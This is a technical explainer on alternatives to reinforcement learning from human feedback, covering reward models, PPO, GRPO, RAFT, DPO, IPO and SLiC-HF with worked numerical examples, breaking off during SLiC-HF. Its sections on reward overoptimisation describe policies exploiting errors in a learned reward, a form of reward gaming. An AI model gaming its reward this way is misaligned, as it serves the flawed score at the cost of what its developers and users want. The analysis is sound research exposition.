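# Alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback: rewards, training stages and changes to the model

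## Preference data, reward models and the objective they serve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method widely known. Researchers have since proposed many alternatives that drop or replace one of its parts. Each alternative starts from human comparisons of responses and specifies what a developer must train, in what order, and on what signal.

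*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The alternatives are easiest to understand as departures from these steps.

### The language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x, written π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. RLHF treats the prompt as the situation and the complete response as the action, so the language model is the policy.

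In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

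That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write such examples and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The drawback is that somebody has to write a good response to every prompt. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

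The model produced by SFT is the starting model that preference training modifies. A frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference model, against which developers measure how far the policy has moved.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one a judge preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the position might have changed. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only that choice, not how strong the preference was or whether the correct name or the caveat decided it.

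To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Those pairs are strongly correlated, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, so they kept each prompt's pairs together in one training batch. Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a model of such data has to allow for two people labelling the same pair differently.

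The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, does this with one number per response. It assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response over another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, then under the model the chance that a labeller prefers B to A is σ(1), about 0.73. The chance of preferring C to B is the same because the difference in reward is the same, and the chance of preferring C to A is σ(2), about 0.88. Two labellers who compared A and B independently would agree only about 61% of the time.

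Nobody observes these rewards, so developers estimate them. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each pair in the data, with winner y_w and loser y_l, the training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and about 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. Minimising the average loss over the dataset is maximum-likelihood estimation, and Liu and colleagues note that it reduces to ordinary logistic regression when the reward is a linear function of fixed features. In practice, the reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted the choices of labellers in their training set only 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time.

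The formula depends only on differences in reward. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 for A, B and C predict the same choices as 0, 1 and 2, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward for a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set this level by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The Bradley–Terry assumption can also be false. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can represent all three preferences, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must also score above C. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the same point about cyclic preferences in general. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute such cycles to different attributes deciding different comparisons. They add a second failure, disagreement between groups of annotators, which pairwise labels alone cannot disentangle. In both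 cases, fitting still produces a reward model, and the training loss alone does not show what went wrong.

### The objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, the natural aim is a policy with a high expected reward. RLHF subtracts a cost for departing from the reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts from a dataset and responses sampled from the policy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. For one prompt, the KL divergence is the sum over all responses of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The positive number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

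*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Without it, the best policy in the three-response example would answer C every time. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include it. The formula does not depend on where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same objective for human preferences and for automatic checks of correctness.

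The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt the best policy is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses. In words: take each response's reference probability, multiply it by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and rescale so that the results add up to one. (The formula has the shape of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior.)

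The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). Substituting this for the reward in the objective for a single prompt leaves

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so every other policy scores lower.

Now give A, B and C reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and keep the rewards at 0, 1 and 2.

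| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight before rescaling, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1 the weights add up to Z = 2.79. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a divergence of 0.32, which leaves a total of 1.03 after subtracting the divergence. The reference model's total is 0.70. Answering C every time gives the full reward of 2 but a divergence of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. Halving β halves the penalty on divergence, and C's share rises from 0.53 to 0.80. B loses a little probability even at β = 1, although its reward is above the reference model's average of 0.70, because C's weight grows faster and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

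Z has three terms in this example, but for real text it has one for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens, and a reward model would have to score each one. Z is the average of exp(r / β) over responses drawn from the reference model, so it can in principle be estimated from samples, but a few rare responses can dominate that average. At β = 0.5, C already accounts for 80% of Z while appearing in only one sample in five. In real text, the responses that matter most may be so unlikely that no sample of practical size contains any. Rafailov and colleagues therefore write that estimating Z takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula hard to use directly.

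So the formula describes a target but gives no practical way to reach it. We can still use it to find the ratio of any two responses' probabilities, because Z cancels. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces C about 1.8 times as often as B, which is (0.2 / 0.3) · exp(1), whatever other responses exist. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, depends on this cancellation.

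### When the learned reward is wrong

Reward overoptimisation occurs when the learned reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. It happens because the reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy that moves far enough towards high scores also moves towards responses with mistaken scores.

Suppose that in the example C's true reward is instead 0.5, but the reward model overrates it at 2. As β falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, the expected learned reward rises from 1.35 to 1.76 to 1.97. The expected true reward rises from 0.40 under the reference model to 0.56 at β = 1, stays there at β = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at β = 0.25.

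Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a language model against a reward model affects the true reward. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled the comparisons instead, and its scores served as the true reward. The team trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised policies against them, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Under both methods, the true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Stronger KL penalties did not improve the true reward at a given divergence; they acted like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

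If the penalty mainly controls how far the policy moves, the safe distance should depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a bound for a simplified setting in which true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 about doubles it.

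They tested the dependence on data over that same range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward they could reach, and plain log M explained 99.0%. For that model, the experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against faster growth than for any exact curve. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and used no human labels.

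### Properties for comparing methods

Six properties distinguish the alternatives to RLHF.

- A method may or may not have a reinforcement-learning stage, in which the current policy generates responses, a reward scores them and the scores drive the update.
- It may or may not train on fixed pairwise rankings, using only which response in each stored pair won.
- It may or may not use a Bayesian posterior, either over responses or over what the reward could be.
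- It accepts certain kinds of reward signal, and it may or may not let a developer change the reward without retraining.
- It needs a certain number of training stages.
- It either changes the language model's weights or leaves them alone.

Alternatives to RLHF can differ from it in their rewards, training stages or changes to the model, and a difference in one does not determine the others. Best-of-n sampling can use the same reward model as RLHF, but it has no reinforcement-learning stage and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. DPO also has no reinforcement-learning stage, but it changes the weights and keeps both the Bradley–Terry assumption and the KL-penalised objective. Removing the separate reward model does not eliminate overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to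 reinforcement learning also describes how win rates change with divergence in DPO-style methods.

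## What a reinforcement-learning stage does and what counts as one

Computing the exact optimum of the RLHF objective requires a sum over every possible response. Reinforcement learning uses samples instead. The language model generates some responses, a reward model scores them, and a small change to the weights makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training repeats this thousands of times.

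One step can be calculated exactly for the example with responses A, B and C. The policy starts at the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the average reward is 0.70. A's reward is below that average, B's is a little above it and C's is well above it. One step of gradient ascent (of size 1, on the logarithms of the probabilities) moves the policy to 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28. Over further steps, B's probability stops rising and then falls, because C's growing share raises the average that B is compared with. At the optimum for β = 1, the reward minus the KL penalty is 1.03 for every response, so none is better than average and the policy stops changing.

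A real language model can produce too many responses for the average to be computed exactly, so every algorithm has to estimate it. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### One update with PPO

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. One round of their training went as follows.

In the sampling step, the current policy generated responses to a batch of 512 prompts. Over the full run, it generated about 256,000 responses to 31,000 distinct prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. These prompts needed no human labels.

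The reward model scored each finished response. The team then subtracted a KL penalty for each token, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, with β = 0.02. A 100-token response therefore loses one point if the policy makes each token about 1.65 times as probable as the reference model does. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that a response scoring one point higher will be preferred 73% of the time, so the policy could move far from the reference model for a modest gain in reward.

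**Estimating advantages.** A token's advantage is how much better the outcome was than expected before that token. PPO gets the expectation from a value model, which reads a partial response and predicts the total reward still to come. Suppose a response has three tokens, its reward is 1.5 and the KL penalty is negligible. The value model predicts 0.8 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 1.2 before the third.

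One estimate of the advantages subtracts each prediction from the final reward, which gives 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. This is noisy because the first token also gets credit for the effects of later tokens. A second estimate takes the change from one prediction to the next (or, for the last token, from its prediction to the final reward), which gives −0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. This is less noisy but relies on the value model being right, and here the two estimates differ on whether the first token helped. PPO implementations usually blend them with a weight λ, where λ = 1 gives the first estimate and λ = 0 the second.

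**Taking a clipped step.** Let ρ be a token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy generated the response, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and had a probability of 0.10 at sampling, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases below 0.08.

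The clip matters because PPO takes several steps on the same batch of samples. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight minibatches and took one step on each. Every ratio is 1 on the first minibatch, but by the eighth, the policy has been updated seven times since it generated the responses. The clip limits how far the policy moves within a round, while the KL penalty limits its distance from the frozen reference model over the whole run.

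The run took about 500 rounds of 512 responses each, or about 4,000 steps in total. Early versions got worse at public reading-comprehension tests such as SQuADv2 and DROP, so the team added ordinary next-token training on pretraining text to every step. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but that figure reflects the combined effect of SFT and reinforcement learning.

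### What PPO costs

PPO keeps up to four models in memory. The table gives their sizes for the largest InstructGPT policy, with an estimate of the memory each one needs.

| Model | Job | Do its weights change? | Parameters | Estimated memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Generates responses and learns from them | Yes | 175 billion | 2,800 GB |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | No | 175 billion | 350 GB |
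| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No | 6 billion | 12 GB |
| Value model | Predicts the remaining reward | Yes | 6 billion | 96 GB |

In these estimates, a frozen model takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter. A model in training takes about 16, because it also needs gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for the optimiser. Intermediate results take additional memory.

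The value model accounts for only 3% of this total because Ouyang and colleagues kept it small. They found that training 175-billion-parameter reward models was less stable, which made them worse starting points for a value model, and that using reward and value models of that size would have greatly increased the computation. The value model is more typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). By the same arithmetic, four models of 7 billion parameters each would need about 252 GB, or 140 GB without the value model. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) write in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* that removing the value model roughly halves memory. That saving is about right for equal-sized models but far too high for InstructGPT.

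Generating responses is the other large use of computing resources. A language model can process all the tokens of an existing response in parallel, but it has to generate a new response one token at a time. Training on stored responses avoids this step. A method that drops the value model still has to generate responses, and may have to generate more of them if it needs several samples per prompt.

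### What REINFORCE and GRPO remove

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is much simpler than PPO. It treats the whole response as one action and changes the weights in the direction

(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where R is the reward minus the KL penalty, b is a baseline, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that raises the response's log-probability fastest. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average update unchanged. Probabilities always sum to one, so pushing all responses up with equal weight cancels out. A good baseline does make the update less noisy, and it can be as crude as a running average of past rewards.

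In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF does not need the parts PPO adds. PPO's designers had in mind policies that start from random weights, where one bad step can ruin training. A language model after SFT already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less erratic. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this by changing PPO one part at a time. The reward was highest at λ = 1, where the value model serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as λ decreased. The clip took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved results.

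They then compared PPO with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples k responses per prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each. GPT-4 judged whether each model's response beat one from the dataset. With k = 4, RLOO won 77.9% of the time on summarising Reddit posts, against 67.6% for PPO. On dialogue, it led by 43.7% to 29.2% with one starting model and by 64.1% to 32.0% with another. The last gap probably overstates the difference between the algorithms, because the PPO model's responses in that experiment averaged 16.5 tokens and the RLOO model's 60.6, which suggests that something went wrong in the PPO run. These results are stronger evidence that the value model was unnecessary in these settings than that PPO is worse by any particular amount.

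Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also replaces the value model with a group of samples. For each prompt it samples G responses, scores them, and gives every token of response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Take four responses with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.87.

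| Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2 | −1.07 | −2.67 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.53 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.60 | 4.00 |

Within a group, the GRPO and RLOO advantages are proportional, so both methods raise and lower the probabilities of the same responses. Adding 10 to every reward would not change either method's advantages. This suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt.

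Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much weight each group gets. If the four rewards were 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, the best response's RLOO advantage would fall to 0.13, but its GRPO advantage would still be 1.41. GRPO therefore gives a difference that may be noise in the reward model almost as much weight as a gap of several points. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 left out the division for this reason. They also discarded groups in which every response had the same reward, since all the advantages in such a group are zero. The developers of Olmo 3 and Mistral's Magistral dropped the KL penalty too, which removes the need for a reference model.

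GRPO keeps PPO's clip but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. It saves memory by removing the value model, but it samples more responses. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, the policy took only one step per batch of samples, so every ratio was 1 and the clip had no effect. This made the method close to REINFORCE with a group baseline. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question from a set of about 144,000 questions. One pass through that set would take about 9.2 million responses, 36 times as many as the whole InstructGPT run.

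In the same experiments, the team drew K answers to each problem from a 7-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO. The most common answer was correct more often after training, but the chance that at least one of the K answers was correct did not improve. The model seems to have become more likely to give right answers that it could already produce. This fits the formula for the optimum, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities and so can't raise a probability of zero. The team suspected that their choice of questions and simple sampling were partly responsible, so the result may not hold for every RL stage.

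### Three features of an RL stage

In an RL stage, the current policy generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training uses the scores to update the policy. PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO all work this way. The responses can come from a slightly older version of the policy, since PPO takes several steps on one batch, but training must keep replacing them with new ones from the updated policy. The reward can come from a trained model or from an automatic check of correctness.

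This combination has practical consequences that its parts don't have separately. The developer has to pay to generate responses throughout training. Overoptimisation can also reinforce itself. If the policy happens to generate a response that the reward model overrates, the high score makes it generate that response more often, and the response gets a high score again. *DeepSeekMath* tried to remedy this by continually retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses, with 10% of the older data mixed in.

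### Hard cases

Several methods have only some of these features, or have them in a weak form.

| Method | Current policy generates the responses? | A reward scores them? | How do scores affect the update? | RL stage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO | Yes | Yes | They set its direction and size | Yes |
| RAFT, with new samples each round | Yes | Yes | They select the response to imitate | Yes |
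| DPO on new pairs, chosen by a reward model | Yes | Yes | They select the winner and loser | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the best of one set of samples | Only at the start | Yes | They select the responses to imitate | No |
| Offline policy gradient | No | Yes | They set its direction and size | No |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No, each pair has only a label | They play no part | No |

Reward-ranked fine-tuning, from *RAFT* (2023), samples k responses per prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model to reproduce it, as in SFT. It then repeats this with the updated model. Ahmadian and colleagues class RAFT as "RL-free" because its loss is supervised. But for the first step on fresh samples, RAFT's update is the same as REINFORCE's, up to a constant factor, if the best of the k responses gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and REINFORCE uses no baseline or KL penalty.

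RAFT discards information. It trains on the last response in the same way whether the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 6 or 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO with two samples per prompt matched or beat RAFT with four in most of their comparisons, and that adding heavy noise to the rewards hurt RAFT more than RLOO. If the noise changes which response gets the highest reward, RAFT trains on the wrong one, while RLOO still learns something from the other responses.

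RAFT's advantage is that generation and training can happen separately, so the models used for each don't have to share memory. The case for calling the method RL weakens as these two steps become more separate. If a developer samples only once, from the SFT model, and filters the responses, the policy learns only from what that model produced. *DeepSeekMath* calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning and treats the version with continual resampling as a separate method.

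DPO on a fixed dataset is the clearest case of a method without an RL stage. It raises the probability of the stored winner relative to the stored loser, without generating or scoring any responses during training. Developers can also run DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks a winner and a loser, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs before the next round. This version has all three features, although the size of the reward gap between winner and loser has no effect. A stricter definition could require the size of reward differences to affect training, which would exclude both RAFT and repeated DPO.

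An offline policy gradient applies the REINFORCE update to a log of scored responses from another policy. To correct for the mismatch between the two policies, it can multiply each update by the current policy's probability for the response divided by the logging policy's. These weights can grow quickly with response length. If the current policy makes each token of a 100-token response only 5% more likely, the response's weight is about 130, so a few responses can dominate training. Weighting also cannot make up for good responses that are missing from the log. The method uses scores as REINFORCE does, but it does not score new responses from the policy it is training.

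Researchers in the wider field would still call this reinforcement learning. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe RL as learning about an unknown environment through interaction, but their survey also covers learning from data that a different policy collected. For language models, *DeepSeekMath* uses the term most broadly. It writes each method's update as a direction that raises a response's probability, multiplied by a coefficient and averaged over some source of data. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fit this form, as does SFT with a coefficient of 1 for every example, so the paper describes all of them as direct or simplified RL. Wang and colleagues adopt the same form and list DPO among RL-based methods, while Wu and colleagues say that DPO removes the RL loop. Lambert covers reinforcement learning, direct alignment and rejection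 sampling in separate chapters.

Some authors use "RL" for the form of the update and others for the cycle of generating and scoring, though they agree about what each algorithm does. The first usage is mathematically sound, but if it includes SFT, the term cannot help a developer choose between methods. The second usage reflects differences in the resources that methods need and in how training can go wrong.

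### "No RL", "no reward model" and "no on-policy data"

These three descriptions are easy to confuse because DPO is popular and usually fits all of them when it uses a fixed dataset. Other methods fit only one or two.

A method can have an RL stage without a reward model. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained it with GRPO on rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Wang and colleagues report that they avoided neural reward models because a policy might learn to exploit one.

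A developer can also use a reward model without an RL stage, by having it label stored pairs of responses and then running DPO on them. The policy being trained need not have generated any of the responses. Liu and colleagues separate two-stage RLHF from one-stage preference optimisation by whether a method trains an explicit reward model, which does not determine whether training uses fresh samples.

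On-policy data, meaning responses from the model in training at or near its current state, does not require an RL stage. For example, people can compare pairs of the current model's responses, and DPO can train the model on their choices. The data is then on-policy, but no response receives a reward score.

The phrase "no value model" causes a similar mix-up. GRPO removes the value model, which predicts rewards, but still needs a source of rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*, the GRPO runs used a reward model that the team had trained from their own 7-billion-parameter pretrained model. Automatic checks of the answers supplied only the labels for training that reward model. Wu and colleagues nevertheless list *DeepSeekMath* as an example of training with automatically checkable rewards, a setting that they say has no reward-model training.

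## Training on fixed pairwise rankings

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss for stored preference pairs from the RLHF objective, using the formula for the optimal policy.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

That formula gives the best policy for a known reward. DPO uses it in the other direction, starting from a policy and asking which reward would make that policy optimal. Solving for the reward gives

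r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The first term needs only two probabilities, which the policy and the reference model supply. The second contains the impractical sum Z(x), but that sum is the same for both responses in a pair. It therefore cancels from the difference in reward, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · log(π_opt(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π_opt(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

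The last step replaces the unknown optimal policy with the policy in training, π. Define the implicit reward as

r̂(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The DPO loss for a pair is then

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

This is the loss used to train the reward model in standard RLHF, except that the language model's own log-probabilities replace the output of a separate network. Fitting the reward and training the policy therefore become one step.

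Dropping Z(x) does not restrict which preferences the method can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals some implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term does not affect the optimal policy. In the three-response example at β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C at the optimum are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is the true reward (0, 1 or 2) minus log Z.

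A gradient step on one pair changes the weights in the direction

β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)].

The bracketed term raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. The factor in front is the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the loser would be preferred, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this factor could cause the language model to degenerate.

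In a comparison of A and C at β = 1, C is the winner. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the gap between them are 0. The loss is then 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. At the optimum, the gap is 2, the loss is 0.13 and the weight is 0.12.

That last weight is not zero, so another pair in which C wins would widen the gap further. Pairs in which A wins keep the gap at 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers choose C over A 88% of the time, and each of those pairs has a weight of 0.12. They choose A 12% of the time, and each of those pairs has a weight of 0.88 in the other direction, so the two effects cancel. If the dataset contains no pair in which A wins, nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing.

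### What is fixed, and what the labels leave out

DPO fixes the dataset, the pairwise form of the loss and the function that links rewards to preferences.

The dataset consists of responses generated and labelled before training. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model to generate both responses in each pair. Developers can also reuse public datasets built from other models' responses. If the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses. Because labels cost more than responses, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate a larger pool of responses and send only the most informative pairs to labellers. In their experiments on film reviews and dialogue, DPO performed better with this selection method than with common alternatives, given the same number of labels.

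Each term of the DPO loss compares a preferred response with a rejected one. The logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference in their rewards into the probability of that preference. DPO assumes this function rather than learning it.

A fixed pairwise ranking records which answer was preferred, but not how strongly. One pair may contain a correct answer and a false one, while another may contain two good answers that differ in a single word. Both pairs have the same kind of label, and both start with a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. If 100 people judged each pair, the split of their votes would show which preference was stronger, but one label per pair can't show this. The policy can recover some of this information from similar pairs elsewhere in the dataset.

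*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) replaces the labels with probabilities from a separately trained preference model. With a logistic loss at β = 1, a target probability of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of 0.20 and a target of 0.95 to a gap of 2.94, so a narrow win has a smaller target gap than a decisive one. The method requires training a second model but still has no RL stage.

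### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the missing counterexamples are a serious weakness of DPO. They start from a general objective, called ΨPO:

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′ | x))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is sampled from the policy, y′ is sampled from a fixed distribution of responses, and τ weights the KL penalty, as β does in RLHF and DPO. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of the preference probability. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward, so setting Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)) gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

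Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% increases its log-odds by about 1, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. If labellers always prefer C to A, only an infinite reward gap between the two fits the data, and the optimal policy never answers A, however large the KL penalty coefficient β is.

Real preferences are seldom so one-sided, but a small sample of labels often makes them look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer C, three independent labels will all favour C about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its reward gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

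Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q, which cannot exceed 1. For a stored pair, let h be the gap in log-ratios:

h = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

The IPO loss is proportional to (h − 1/(2τ))², so it rises again if the gap h exceeds the target of 1/(2τ), whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and the first is always preferred. DPO pushes the first response's probability towards 1 however strong the penalty is. Under IPO, the probability ends at 0.99 for τ = 0.1, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.51 for τ = 10, so the developer can again control how far the policy moves.

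A fixed target can leave a pair ranked wrongly even when the loss is zero. In the three-response example, the reference model makes A 2.5 times as likely as C. If C wins the training pair and τ = 1, the loss reaches zero while A is still 1.5 times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss ranks a pair wrongly whenever the reference model favours the loser by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability. A smaller τ fixes the ranking but weakens the penalty for every other pair. Because IPO uses the same target for every stored pair, it does not recover the size of a preference either.

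The original paper's evidence for IPO comes from problems with two to four possible responses and no language model. In one test, the dataset held three comparisons, A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. This result confirms the mathematics but does not show how often the problem arises in a language model, which shares its weights across prompts and whose training may stop long before the gaps become extreme.

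### SLiC-HF and the wider family of losses

Sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, or SLiC-HF, limits the gap in a different way. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use the loss

max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ · log π(y_target | x).

The first term is a hinge loss that is zero when the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by at least δ. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on a target response, which keeps the policy near its starting point without holding a reference model in memory.

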